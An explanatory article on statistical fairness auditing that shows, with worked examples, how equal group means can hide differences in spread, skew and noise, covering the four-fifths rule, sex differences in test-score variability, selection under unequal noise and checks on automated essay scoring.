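# Group averages, spread and skew: what fairness audits miss when they compare only means

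## Averages, spread and skew in a fairness audit

A fairness audit checks whether a system that scores, grades or selects people gives worse results to some groups than to others. The system may be software, such as a model that predicts which students will fail a course, or a human procedure, such as an interview panel. The auditor groups people's recorded results by an attribute such as sex or ethnicity, computes one or two figures for each group and compares them. Hiring, lending and education are typical settings.

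Those figures are usually averages of some kind. Averages are a reasonable place to start, but two groups can have the same average and still fare differently. Everyone in one group may be close to the average, while in the other most people do slightly better than average and a few do very badly. An auditor who compares only the averages will report no difference.

### What auditors compare

A fairness audit starts with a table that has one row per person. One column records the person's group, and another records the outcome, which is whatever the system gave the person or did to them. Some outcomes are yes/no, such as whether the person was hired or approved. Others are numbers, such as an exam mark, a predicted probability of dropping out or the size of a loan. An error can also be an outcome, recorded either as yes/no (whether the prediction was wrong) or as a number (how many marks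 it was off by). Sometimes another column records what actually happened, such as whether the borrower repaid.

Audits usually compare groups by their average score or, when the system makes decisions, by their selection rate, which is the share of the group that the system selects. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes traditional auditing as mainly checking whether groups receive favourable decisions at similar rates. Where records show who merited selection, auditors add error rates. The true positive rate is the share selected among people who merited selection (such as borrowers who would repay), and the false positive rate is the share selected among people who did not. Wang (2026) points out in *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning* that many measures of group fairness are differences or ratios of such rates.

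An audit that measures the difference between groups needs a maximum acceptable gap. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) counts a model as compliant in its tests if the gap is no more than 0.05, or five percentage points. If the audit uses a ratio instead, it needs a minimum, and the best-known one comes from American employment law. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, part of the guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978, enforcement agencies generally take an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact.

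It is a rule of thumb, with exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting made the pool of applicants unusual. One of Wang's worked examples shows why the small-numbers exception matters. A system selects 12 of 40 people in one group and 80 of 200 in another, which is 30% against 40%. The impact ratio is 0.75, so the system fails the rule. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 26 points against the smaller group to 6 points in its favour, and so includes no gap at all. (A ratio also reacts more strongly when few people pass than when most do.)

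The rule's legal status is now uncertain. In June, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent. The same opinion describes them as still in effect. The EEOC intends to rescind them, and its proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for the change to take effect. Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, would keep its own provisions on disparate impact, which private plaintiffs and state agencies can enforce. The 0.8 threshold is also widely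 used outside the guidelines. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) models an auditor who computes the ratio from data the audited organisation supplies and compares it with a required level, often 0.8.

### Twenty exam marks

Suppose two groups of ten students sit the same exam, marked out of 100.

- Group A: 53, 55, 58, 59, 59, 61, 61, 62, 65, 67
- Group B: 22, 47, 55, 60, 63, 66, 69, 71, 73, 74

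The **mean**, or average, is the sum of the marks divided by the number of students. Both groups total 600, so both means are 60. The **median** is the middle mark, or the midpoint of the middle two if the number of students is even. The median is 60 in group A and 64.5 in group B.

The **standard deviation** measures spread. It is the square root of the **variance**, which is the average squared distance of the marks from the mean. The standard deviation is 4 marks in group A (variance 16) and 15 marks in group B (variance 225).

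**Skewness** measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is calculated by dividing each mark's distance from the mean by the standard deviation, cubing the results and averaging them. Cubing keeps the minus signs and gives large distances more weight, so a long tail of low marks makes the skewness negative and a long tail of high marks makes it positive. In group A the cubes cancel, so the skewness is 0. In group B it is about −1.5, which is entirely due to the student with 22 marks, since the other nine cubes add up to slightly more than zero.

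A **quantile** is the mark that a given share of the group scores at or below. The 20% quantile is 55 in group A and 47 in group B, and the median is the 50% quantile. A **tail** is the highest or lowest few per cent of the group. Each group has only ten students, so its lowest tenth is one student, who scored 53 in group A and 22 in group B.

Finally, the **cumulative distribution function**, F(x), gives the share of the group with marks at or below x. F(50) is 0 for group A and 0.2 for group B, and F(64) is 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B. All the other figures can be calculated from this function, but it can't be reconstructed from any one of them.

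| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 60 |
| Median | 60 | 64.5 |
| Standard deviation | 4 | 15 |
| Skewness | 0 | −1.5 |
| 20% quantile | 55 | 47 |
| Lowest mark | 53 | 22 |

The two groups have the same mean, but group B is 4.5 marks ahead on the median and 31 marks behind in the lowest tenth. Wang argues that neither the mean nor the median is better in general and that choosing between them is a value judgement, because medians reflect the typical experience and can hide rare but severe harms, while means respond to extreme values. Here the mark of 22 lowers the mean, but the good marks at the other end offset it.

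Wang also warns against dropping outliers automatically, because they are often the people with the worst outcomes. In this example, removing the student who got 22 raises group B's mean to 64.2, which makes the group look favoured even though it had the worst result in the exam.

### Why one number is enough for a decision but not for a score

For yes/no outcomes none of this arises. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the system selects a share p of a group, the group's mean is p, so the selection rate is itself an average. A share p of the people lie 1−p above that mean and a share 1−p lie p below it, which makes the variance

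p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p).

For a yes/no outcome, the approval rate p determines both the variance and the skewness. If a lender approves 30% of men and 30% of women, the decisions have the same spread and shape in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.46. The lender may still be unfair, because a model can reach equal rates while relying on different proxies for different groups, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* notes. No other statistic computed from the yes/no column would reveal this.

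Two groups can have the same mean score but very different spreads. With a mean of 60 out of 100, the standard deviation can be anywhere from 0, if everybody gets 60, to about 49, if 60% of the group get full marks and the rest get nothing.

The formal definitions reflect this. Demographic parity, probably the most studied fairness criterion, requires outcomes to be statistically independent of group. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) spells out that for a yes/no prediction this is equivalent to equal means, whereas for a continuous score equal means follow from parity but do not establish it. *Constrained Reweighting of Distributions* (2023) gives the two versions side by side, both taken from earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues. The weak version asks only for equal expected scores. The full version is

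P(score ≥ z | group A) = P(score ≥ z | group B), for every z.

In words, whatever cutoff z anyone might choose, the same share of each group must reach it. For an exam in whole marks out of 100, that is a hundred conditions, where equality of means is one. The twenty marks above meet the one and fail most of the hundred:

| Cutoff | Group A at or above | Group B at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
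| 59 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 64 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 70 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

With a pass mark of 59, an audit of selection rates finds perfect parity. Group A has the higher selection rate at every pass mark from 23 to 58, and group B has the higher rate at every pass mark from 60 to 74, with a large lead at 64.

Group A's leads at low cutoffs and group B's leads at higher ones must cancel out, because the number of cutoffs that a group's members clear between them is the sum of their marks, and both groups total 600. A student with 22 marks, for example, clears the 22 cutoffs from 1 to 22. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proves a general result of this kind for scores between 0 and 1: the gap in means can never exceed the gap in selection rates averaged over all cutoffs. The gap in means can be far smaller, though. In the paper's toy example, one group has scores of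 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, and everyone in the other has 0.5. Both means are 0.5, but a cutoff of 0.5 selects one person in five from the first group and everybody from the second.

Han and colleagues provide some evidence from real data that two groups can have nearly equal average predictions but different distributions, at least when developers aim to equalise the averages. They trained two small neural networks to predict employment from US census survey data, and penalised one of them during training for any gap between its average predictions for men and for women. That network's two averages came out almost equal, but the distributions of its predictions still differed between the sexes. A developer can therefore satisfy the usual measure without achieving the fairness it is meant to capture. This was a demonstration on a standard research dataset, not a survey of systems in use,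 so it does not show how common the pattern is in practice.

The habit of comparing mean scores probably grew out of the yes/no case. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024) observe in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* that most research on algorithmic fairness concerns yes/no outputs, for which comparing means is enough. They also find that most earlier work defines disparity as a difference or ratio of means. Many methods built for continuous outputs equalise only the means, such as the average loan to men and to women, though a growing number try to equalise the whole distribution. New York City's first draft of an audit rule for hiring software also compared average scores.

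Convenience must also be one reason audits compare only means. A mean is one number per group, textbooks give a formula for its uncertainty, and developers can penalize a difference in means during training. For some purposes, comparing means is enough, such as checking whether a scholarship fund pays out as much per head to women as to men.

### Three problems that look similar

Simpson's paradox is the easiest to confuse with unequal spread, because it too can lie behind matching totals. It occurs when a pattern that holds inside every subgroup vanishes or reverses once someone pools the subgroups. Ghassemi and colleagues give the example of an invented lender that approves 50% of men and 50% of women:

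| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of male applicants | Share of female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |

At each income level, men do better by 20 points, and the totals match only because far more of the women have high incomes. An auditor needs income data to see this problem, but can then find it by comparing ordinary averages within each level. Groups A and B differ in the marks themselves, so the auditor needs no other variable to see the difference.

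The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's outcome from a group figure, such as assuming that a student scored about 60 because the group's mean was 60, when the student got 22. Comparing two means does not require this inference, but the groups' distributions can differ even when both means are accurate.

Sampling error is how much an average would vary if the auditor drew a new sample of people. It shrinks as the sample grows, and a hundred times as many students would cut it to a tenth. But group B's standard deviation would stay at around 15 marks however many students sat the exam.

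More data will not close the gap between groups A and B. Data and arithmetic can reveal most of what the average hides, but it is harder to determine whether what it hides is unfair. Group B's wider spread could mean that its students differ more in what they know, or that the examiner marked their scripts less consistently, and the twenty marks would look the same in either case.

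## Equal averages, unequal spread: what happens at a cutoff

Many systems use a cutoff to turn scores into decisions. A university might admit applicants with at least a certain mark, or a college might offer extra help to students whose predicted mark is too low. When two groups have the same average but one is more spread out, the more spread-out group usually has a larger share of its members above a high cutoff and a smaller share above a low one.

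### The share of a group that reaches a cutoff

The arithmetic is simplest if scores follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve in which about 68% of people are within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. Many test scores are approximately normal. *A Note on Over- and Under-Representation Among Populations with Normally-Distributed Traits* (Fox and Hill, 2021) gives the smoothed scores of the SAT, a US college admissions test, as an example.

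The mean μ and the standard deviation σ describe a normal distribution completely. To find the share of a group that reaches a cutoff c, an auditor first works out how many standard deviations the cutoff lies from the mean, which is (c − μ)/σ. The function Φ, available in any spreadsheet, gives the share of the group below that point. The rest reach the cutoff:

share selected = 1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ)

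Now suppose two groups have the same μ but different σ. A cutoff above or below the mean is fewer standard deviations away for the group with the larger σ, because c − μ is divided by a larger number. A larger share of that group therefore passes when the cutoff is above the mean, and a larger share fails when it is below. When the cutoff is at the mean, half of each group passes.

In this example, two groups have normally distributed marks with a mean of 50 and standard deviations of 8 and 12. A cutoff of 65 is 15 marks above the mean, which is 15/8 = 1.875 standard deviations for the narrow group and 15/12 = 1.25 for the wide one. Since Φ(1.875) is 0.970 and Φ(1.25) is 0.894, 3.0% of the narrow group and 10.6% of the wide group are selected. With a pass mark of 35, the same percentages fail.

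| Cutoff | Narrow group passes | Wide group passes | Impact ratio | Wide group's failure rate ÷ narrow group's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 3.0% | 10.6% | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| 55 | 26.6% | 33.8% | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 42 | 84.1% | 74.8% | 0.89 | 1.6 |
| 35 | 97.0% | 89.4% | 0.92 | 3.5 |

An audit of average scores would show no difference between these groups, and neither would an audit of selection rates at a cutoff of 50. But members of the wide group are three and a half times as likely as members of the other group to get in at a cutoff of 65, and three and a half times as likely to fail at a cutoff of 35.

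### Why the four-fifths rule misses the low cutoff

The gap in pass rates is about 7.5 percentage points at both cutoffs, 65 and 35. But the four-fifths rule uses the ratio of pass rates. At 65 the ratio is 3.0% to 10.6%, or 0.29, far below the 0.8 threshold. At 35 it is 89.4% to 97.0%, or 0.92, so the employer passes.

No pass rate can exceed 100%, so a group in which at least 80% pass cannot have an impact ratio below 0.8, even if almost no one in the other group fails. In this example, the ratio stays at about 0.89 or higher for every cutoff below the mean. Even if one group's standard deviation were double the other's, it would not fall below 0.82. For normal scores with equal means, the rule can therefore flag the narrow group's disadvantage at high cutoffs but will hardly ever flag the wide group's at low ones.

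Fred Oswald, a Rice University psychologist who works on selection tests, raised this asymmetry in September 2022, when New York City was drafting audit rules for hiring software. His public comment appears on the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection consultation page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022). Oswald pointed out that a four-fifths rule for selection works differently from a five-fourths rule for rejection, although the two are conceptually the same. Selection rates of 1.5% and 2% violate the four-fifths rule even though they differ by only half a percentage point, while rates of 76% and 95% satisfy it despite a 19-point gap.

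Comparing rejection rates reverses both conclusions. In Oswald's first pair, the rejection rates are 98.5% and 98%, which are practically equal. In the second, they are 24% and 5%, so one group is rejected almost five times as often as the other.

*Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) explains that the 1978 guidelines do not require an employer to show that a test is valid if the test has no adverse impact. Validation is costly, so employers have a strong incentive to stay above the four-fifths threshold. An employer with a low pass mark can stay above it while failing one group several times as often as another.

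Courts are less likely to miss this kind of disparity. Raghavan and Kim note that federal appeals courts have refused to treat the four-fifths ratio as the legal test of disparate impact, and that judges generally look at statistical significance, using tests such as Fisher's exact test and the chi-squared test. Those tests give the same result whether the analyst counts passes or failures. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap between 970 and 894 passes would be far larger than chance could explain.

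### Variance ratios and tail ratios

Researchers have two standard ways to describe a difference in spread. The **variance ratio** is one group's variance divided by the other's. In research on sex differences, the male variance is usually the numerator, as in *Gender Differences in the Distribution of Creativity Scores*, so a ratio of 1.2 means the male variance is 20% larger. In the example above, the wide group's variance is 144 and the narrow group's is 64, which gives a ratio of 2.25.

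The **tail ratio** is the share of one group beyond an extreme cutoff divided by the other group's share. For the wide group it is 3.5 both above 65 and below 35. Unlike the impact ratio, it always counts the people in the tail, so it works the same way at the top and the bottom.

Two groups have one variance ratio, but their tail ratio depends on the cutoff. In the example, the tail ratio rises from 3.5 at a cutoff of 65 to 7.7 at 70. With normal scores it keeps rising as the cutoff moves further from the average, so a small difference in spread can matter a great deal in a very selective process. *Gender Differences in the Distribution of Creativity Scores* makes a similar point about gifted and special education, where the extremes matter more than the average.

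### Where the simple result needs care

Real scores are never exactly normal, but the direction of the result is the same for any two groups whose scores have the same symmetrical shape, stretched by different amounts around the same centre. The size of the effect varies with the shape. For example, the Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal. If both groups followed it, with standard deviations of 8 and 12 as before, 3.5% and 8.5% would reach 65, and the impact ratio would be 0.41 instead of 0.29.

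Fox and Hill give a more extreme case, the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so fat that it has no standard deviation. If two groups follow this distribution and one is twice as spread out as the other, its share above a cutoff approaches twice the other group's share as the cutoff rises. If the two groups instead follow normal distributions with different spreads, the ratio between their shares grows without limit.

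Skewed scores can reverse the result. Suppose that half of one group score 47 and half score 53, while nine-tenths of a second group score 52 and one-tenth score 32. Both means are 50, and the standard deviations are 3 and 6. At a cutoff of 53, which is above the mean, half of the first group passes and nobody in the second does. The second group's extra spread comes from a few very low scores, which don't help anyone reach the cutoff. An auditor therefore can't tell from means and standard deviations alone which group a cutoff favours, and has to count the people on each side of it.

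An audit cannot measure selection rates at the actual cutoff if nobody has chosen it yet. A company that sells a scoring tool may not know what cutoffs its customers will use, and an employer with a fixed number of jobs has no cutoff until the applications are in. If equal numbers of applicants come from the two groups, with standard deviations of 8 and 12, and there are jobs for half of them, each group gets half the jobs. The group with the wider spread gets about 72% of the jobs if there are enough for 10% of applicants, and about 95% if there are enough for 1%. A rise in applications can therefore create a large disparity without any change to the test or the groups. The audit should at least report selection rates at several plausible cutoffs, or plot the impact ratio for all of them.

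Group means are also rarely identical. If they differ slightly, the cutoff at which both groups have the same selection rate is no longer at the mean. Setting the two values of (c − μ)/σ equal and solving for c gives

c = (μ₁σ₂ − μ₂σ₁)/(σ₂ − σ₁).

Suppose the narrow group's mean is 52 and the wide group's is still 50. The two groups then have equal selection rates at a cutoff of 56. At a cutoff of 65, 5.2% of the narrow group and 10.6% of the wide group are selected, so the group with the higher average is selected about half as often. An auditor who looked only at the means would wrongly name the wide group as disadvantaged.

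If the group with the wider spread also has the higher mean, both differences increase its share of the top scorers. Fox and Hill compare two groups of equal size, one with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the other with a mean of 101 and a standard deviation of 11. Roughly four out of five people in the top 0.1% come from the second group. But the formula gives a break-even point of 90, and at any cutoff below that, the second group has more failures despite its higher average. At a cutoff of 75, its failure rate is 0.9%, against 0.6% in the first group.

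Fox and Hill also prove that whenever two normal groups have different variances, the wider one has a larger share of its members in both extreme tails, whatever the means. For large mean gaps, this has no practical importance. If the narrow group had a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 10, and the wide group had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 11, the wide group would have the larger share only above cutoffs higher than 210. Nobody scores that high, because 210 is ten standard deviations above the narrow group's mean.

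### Boys' and girls' test scores

The largest body of evidence on unequal spread concerns the sexes. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, provides some of the newest. According to OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, boys' scores have a larger standard deviation than girls' in every subject, both on average across OECD countries and in most of the individual countries and economies that took part. The OECD averages are as follows, with gaps in score points:

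| | Science | Reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in means | Girls +1 | Girls +30 | Boys +13 |
| Gap among the weakest students (10th percentile) | Girls +12 | Girls +40 | Boys +3 |
| Gap among the strongest students (90th percentile) | Boys +10 | Girls +19 | Boys +24 |
| Below the baseline level | 27% of boys, 24% of girls | 37% of boys, 25% of girls | 33% of boys, 36% of girls |
| At the top two levels | 8% of boys, 6% of girls | 5% of boys, 7% of girls | 10% of boys, 6% of girls |

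In science, boys and girls have nearly equal means but unequal spread. Their averages differ by one point, while the OECD estimates that students of this age gain about 20 points in a year of schooling. Yet girls are ahead among weak students and boys among strong ones. In reading and mathematics, the means differ as well as the spread. Boys' wider spread makes their deficit in reading larger among weak students and smaller among strong ones. In mathematics, it nearly cancels boys' lead among weak students and almost doubles it among strong ones.

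SAT results show how unequal spread affects the four-fifths rule. Fox and Hill reproduce the 2016 figures for about 1.8 million students, in which 7.6% of men and 5.2% of women scored 1400 or more. A college that admitted everyone with those scores would have an impact ratio of 0.69 and would break the rule. Only 0.33% of men and 0.19% of women scored below 600. Men were therefore 1.8 times as likely to miss a cutoff of 600, but the impact ratio there is 0.999. These students are not a random sample of their age group, since many chose to take the test and more women than men did so.

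Representative samples from many countries give a better idea of the usual variance ratio. Between 1995 and 2016, PISA and two other international series, TIMSS (mathematics and science) and PIRLS (reading), tested millions of pupils in more than 100 countries. On average, boys' variance was 1.12 times girls' in mathematics, 1.13 times in science and 1.16 times in reading. Boys had the larger variance in about 19 out of 20 national results, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Girls had a significantly larger variance in fewer than one in 100.

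The ratio of boys' spread to girls' spread varied by country. In mathematics, it ranged from 0.96 in Algeria to 1.43 in Saudi Arabia, and in reading it reached 1.75 in Saudi Arabia. PISA 2025 also has exceptions to the average pattern. In seven countries and economies, the strongest girls outscored the strongest boys in science, and in Finland more girls than boys reached the top levels.

These ratios are far smaller than the 2.25 in the worked example. A variance ratio of 1.14 means boys' standard deviation is about 7% larger than girls'. With normal scores and equal means, 6.2% of boys would reach a cutoff that 5% of girls reach, which gives an impact ratio of 0.81. At a cutoff that only 1% of girls reach, the ratio would be 0.68. So a difference in spread of this size would hardly matter for an ordinary pass mark, but it could matter for a scholarship that goes to one student in a hundred.

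American studies and school grades show a similar pattern. *Uncovering sex/gender differences of arithmetic in the human brain*, a review, reports that Hedges and Nowell found larger male variance in six national data sets. It also describes a meta-analysis by Lindberg and colleagues in which the male advantage in average mathematics scores was 0.07 standard deviations in general and low-ability samples but 0.4 in highly selective ones. A wider male spread would produce this larger gap in selective samples, although those samples may also differ in who chose to enter them.

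Stockholm University's *School grades in STEM and non-STEM fields* summarises a meta-analysis of 227 studies with more than 800,000 students of each sex. Girls' grades were higher on average and less variable than boys'. Both differences were smaller at university, probably because universities had already selected their students. Neither difference had changed significantly in eight decades.

### The dispute over causes

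The idea that males vary more than females is politically charged. *Variability Matters* traces it to Havelock Ellis, who proposed it in 1894 to explain why men were over-represented both among people with intellectual disabilities and among the eminent. Others have since used it to explain the shortage of women on Harvard's mathematics faculty. But finding that males' test scores vary more does not establish why they do, and it is little help in explaining careers, which also depend on preferences, encouragement and discrimination.

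Some researchers favour an evolutionary explanation for the wider spread among males. *An Evolutionary Theory for the Variability Hypothesis* (2017) uses the same arithmetic as a selection cutoff. If females accept only a minority of males as mates, a more variable group of males has more members above the cutoff and leaves more offspring. If females accept most males, the less variable group does better. This mathematical model shows how a wider male spread could have evolved, but not that it did.

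Jonathan Kane and Janet Mertz argued that if greater male variability in mathematics were innate, the variance ratio should be much the same in every country, but it differs between countries. *Fundamental Errors in Kane and Mertz's Alleged Debunking of Greater Male Variability* (2021) rejects their analysis. The differences suggest that social conditions affect the ratio, but they cannot rule out a biological contribution, because the two could act together.

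Attempts to link the ratio to social conditions have given mixed results. In the international tests, the ratio tends to be lower in countries where women take a larger part in the economy, but in mathematics and science it tends to be higher where women are better educated. It is also higher where girls are further ahead on average. These are all correlations across countries, which differ in many other ways.

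Evidence from bodies and brains does not settle the matter either. *Variability in variability* reports that Karl Pearson's early measurements of body parts showed, if anything, "a slightly greater female variability". Leta Hollingworth then measured 1,000 newborn boys and 1,000 newborn girls and found that some traits varied more in boys, some more in girls and others equally. In medical research, many people have assumed that women vary more because of the menstrual cycle, and have used this assumption to justify leaving them out of studies.

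More recently, *More similarity than difference* compared brain structure in children aged 9 to 11. Boys varied more in most measures of brain volume, but the two sexes overlapped heavily. Average differences in individual regions were negligible after adjustment for factors such as total brain volume. A difference in the spread of brain volumes doesn't explain a difference in the spread of test scores, and by age nine children have had years of different experiences.

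Some of the difference may come from the tests themselves. PISA's mathematics and science questions require a fair amount of reading, so boys' wide spread in reading could carry over into their scores in those subjects. Scoring noise could also contribute.

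## Real differences between people or noise in the scoring

As with the twenty exam marks, an auditor can't tell from scores alone whether a wide spread comes from real differences between people or from noisy measurement. This matters because noise puts some people on the wrong side of a cutoff by luck, and may do so more often in one group than in another.

### True scores, errors and reliability

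Testing specialists treat a score as a sum:

observed score = true score + error

A person's true score is the average they would get over many repetitions of the measurement, for instance if a hundred examiners marked the same script. The error is the gap between that average and the one mark the person actually got. If errors are unrelated to true scores, the variances add up:

variance of observed scores = variance of true scores + variance of errors

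**Reliability** is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores. It runs from 0, when the scores are pure noise, to 1, when they contain no noise.

In the exam example, group B's marks had a variance of 225. Perhaps 200 of that came from differences between the scripts and 25 from inconsistent marking, for a reliability of 0.89. Or perhaps 75 came from the scripts and 150 from the marking, for a reliability of 0.33. One mark per student isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues make the same point in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* about test scores that vary more in one sex, and they think a mixture of the two causes is more likely than either alone.

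A second measurement separates real differences from noise. If two examiners mark the same scripts independently and make errors of similar size, the correlation between their marks equals the reliability, which is the share of the variance in marks that comes from differences in true scores. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) uses this method at ETS, which runs the TOEFL and GRE tests. On one question from an English test for schoolchildren, scored from 0 to 2, examiners' marks had a standard deviation of 0.63 and a correlation of 0.82. True scores therefore account for 82% of the variance, and their standard deviation is 0.63 × √0.82, or about 0.57.

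What counts as error depends on what the tester repeats. Having a second examiner mark the same essay shows how much examiners disagree, but not whether the student would have written a better essay on another topic. It also doesn't reveal a prejudice that all examiners share. If they all mark down a dialect, the penalty becomes part of the true score, and the reliability can still be high.

Reliability also depends on how much people's true scores vary. If the error standard deviation is 5 marks, reliability is 0.8 in a group whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 marks and 0.5 in a group whose true scores have a standard deviation of 5. The examiners are equally consistent in both groups. An auditor who wants to know whether one group gets noisier marks should therefore compare the error variances as well as the reliabilities.

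### Selecting people when one group is harder to judge

Noise can differ between groups because the selector has had more practice assessing one of them. Emelianov and colleagues give the example of French chief executives. Between 2016 and 2020, only one of the country's top 40 companies had a woman in the post, so recruiters had little experience of judging female candidates. Similarly, a university may judge applicants from its own country's schools more accurately than applicants from abroad.

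Emelianov and colleagues model a selector who sees each candidate's true quality plus random noise, where the amount of noise depends on the candidate's group. They compare two ways of choosing. One selector takes the highest raw scores, either because nobody knows how noisy each group's scores are or because the rules forbid using group membership. The other knows the noise levels and takes the people with the highest expected quality:

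expected quality = group mean + reliability × (score − group mean)

The formula moves every score towards the group's mean, because an extreme score is probably due in part to luck. It moves scores further when they are noisier.

Suppose true quality has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 in one group and 15 in the other.

| | Low-noise group | High-noise group |
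|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of observed scores | 11.2 | 18.0 |
| Reliability | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Expected quality of someone who scores 70 | 66 | 56 |
| Selected at a raw cutoff of 70 | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| Selected at an expected-quality cutoff of 65 | 4.7% | 0.3% |

The raw cutoff favours the high-noise group because its observed scores are more spread out. The expected-quality cutoff favours the low-noise group by a larger factor. To reach an expected quality of 65, a candidate needs a score of about 69 in the low-noise group and about 99 in the high-noise group. Both results reverse if the selector takes more than half of all candidates.

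The two groups are equally good, so neither outcome reflects a difference in merit. A group's selection rate is also a poor guide to how well the selector treats its members. At the raw cutoff of 70, an outstanding candidate with a true quality of 80 has a 98% chance of selection in the low-noise group and a 75% chance in the high-noise group. At the expected-quality cutoff, the chances are 99% and 11%. Outstanding candidates in the high-noise group do worse under both rules, even though the raw cutoff over-represents their group. The places go instead to mediocre candidates with lucky scores. At the raw cutoff, someone with a true quality of 60 has a 2% chance in the low-noise group and a 25% chance in the high-noise group.

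### Statistical discrimination

Economists use the term **statistical discrimination** for unequal treatment that arises, even without prejudice, because decision-makers lack information about individuals and rely on what they know about groups. Emelianov and colleagues trace the idea of unequal noise to the economist Edmund Phelps, who used it in 1972 to explain racial differences in pay. In his model, employers see a noisy test of each worker's productivity and pay the worker's expected productivity. With the numbers above, a worker who scores 70 would earn 66 in the low-noise group and 56 in the high-noise group, while a worker who scores 30 would earn 34 and 44, respectively.

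High scorers in the noisier group lose pay and low scorers gain it, so average pay is 50 in both groups. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain objected in 1977 that equal average pay for equal average productivity is hardly discrimination against a group as a whole. They argued that the noisier group would earn less on average if employers disliked risk and paid less for workers whose productivity was uncertain.

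In hiring, unlike wage-setting, an applicant with a low score gains nothing when the formula raises their expected quality from 34 to 44, because the employer rejects them either way. Applicants with high scores still lose when the formula lowers their expected quality. A selective employer can therefore hire few people from the noisier group even if it isn't averse to risk.

### When equal selection rates improve the selection

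Emelianov and colleagues tested whether a fairness rule must lower the quality of the people selected, as many people assume. They used a general version of the four-fifths rule, in which each group's selection rate must be at least a chosen fraction of the other's. A fraction of 0.8 gives the ordinary rule, and a fraction of 1 requires equal rates.

In the example, where the groups are equal in size, the raw cutoff of 70 selects 8.5% of all candidates. The following table shows the results of different rules that select the same number of candidates.

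| Rule | Low-noise group selected | High-noise group selected | Average true quality of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw scores | 3.7% | 13.4% | 61.2 |
| Highest raw scores, subject to the four-fifths rule | 7.6% | 9.5% | 63.0 |
| Equal selection rates | 8.5% | 8.5% | 63.3 |
| Highest expected quality | 13.4% | 3.7% | 63.9 |

Selecting at equal rates from both groups raises average quality by about two points compared with taking the highest raw scores. The last people to get in under the raw cutoff have an expected quality of 66 in one group and 56 in the other, so replacing some of those from the second group with more people from the first improves the selection. Emelianov and colleagues prove that equal rates improve average quality whenever true quality follows the same normal distribution in both groups, the scores are unbiased and the selector takes any share of candidates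 other than half. If the selector takes exactly half, equal rates make no difference.

If a selector already uses expected quality, requiring equal selection rates can only lower the average quality of those selected, here by about half a point. Emelianov and colleagues also prove that if the noisier group is a minority and average quality is not negative, the best selection is at most twice as good as one with equal rates.

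They then tried distributions of quality that are far from normal, including one in which a minority of candidates has a large share of the total quality. Compared with raw scores, equal rates raised average quality by up to 60% and occasionally lowered it, but never by more than 0.1%. But this result can fail when the scores are biased against one group as well as noisy, or when the groups differ in true quality.

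In the second exception, the observed scores are the same as before, with standard deviations of 11.2 and 18.0, but the noise is 5 in both groups and true quality varies more in the group with the wider spread. Someone in that group who scores 70 has an expected quality of 68, compared with 66 for someone with the same score in the other group. Equal rates would lower the average quality of those selected from 75.3 to 73.4. This is a serious problem for auditors, because with the same table of scores, equal rates could either improve selection or worsen it, and only evidence about the noise can show which.

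### The testing industry's check on automated graders

Auditors can apply all this well to automated grading of student writing, because human marks for the same essays are often available. The industry's usual check compares averages. The **standardised mean difference** is the difference between the average machine and human scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) set out guidelines for high-stakes tests, and testing companies still use the limits credited to it. The standardised mean difference should be smaller than 0.15 in either direction. The correlation between human and machine scores, or their **quadratic weighted kappa**, should be at least 0.70. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small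 ones.

The 2012 paper is often credited with a stricter limit of 0.10 for individual groups of students. But Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the state's reading and writing tests, applies 0.15 to student groups as well. The limit matters because about 72% of that spring's 9.7 million scores came from the scoring engine alone.

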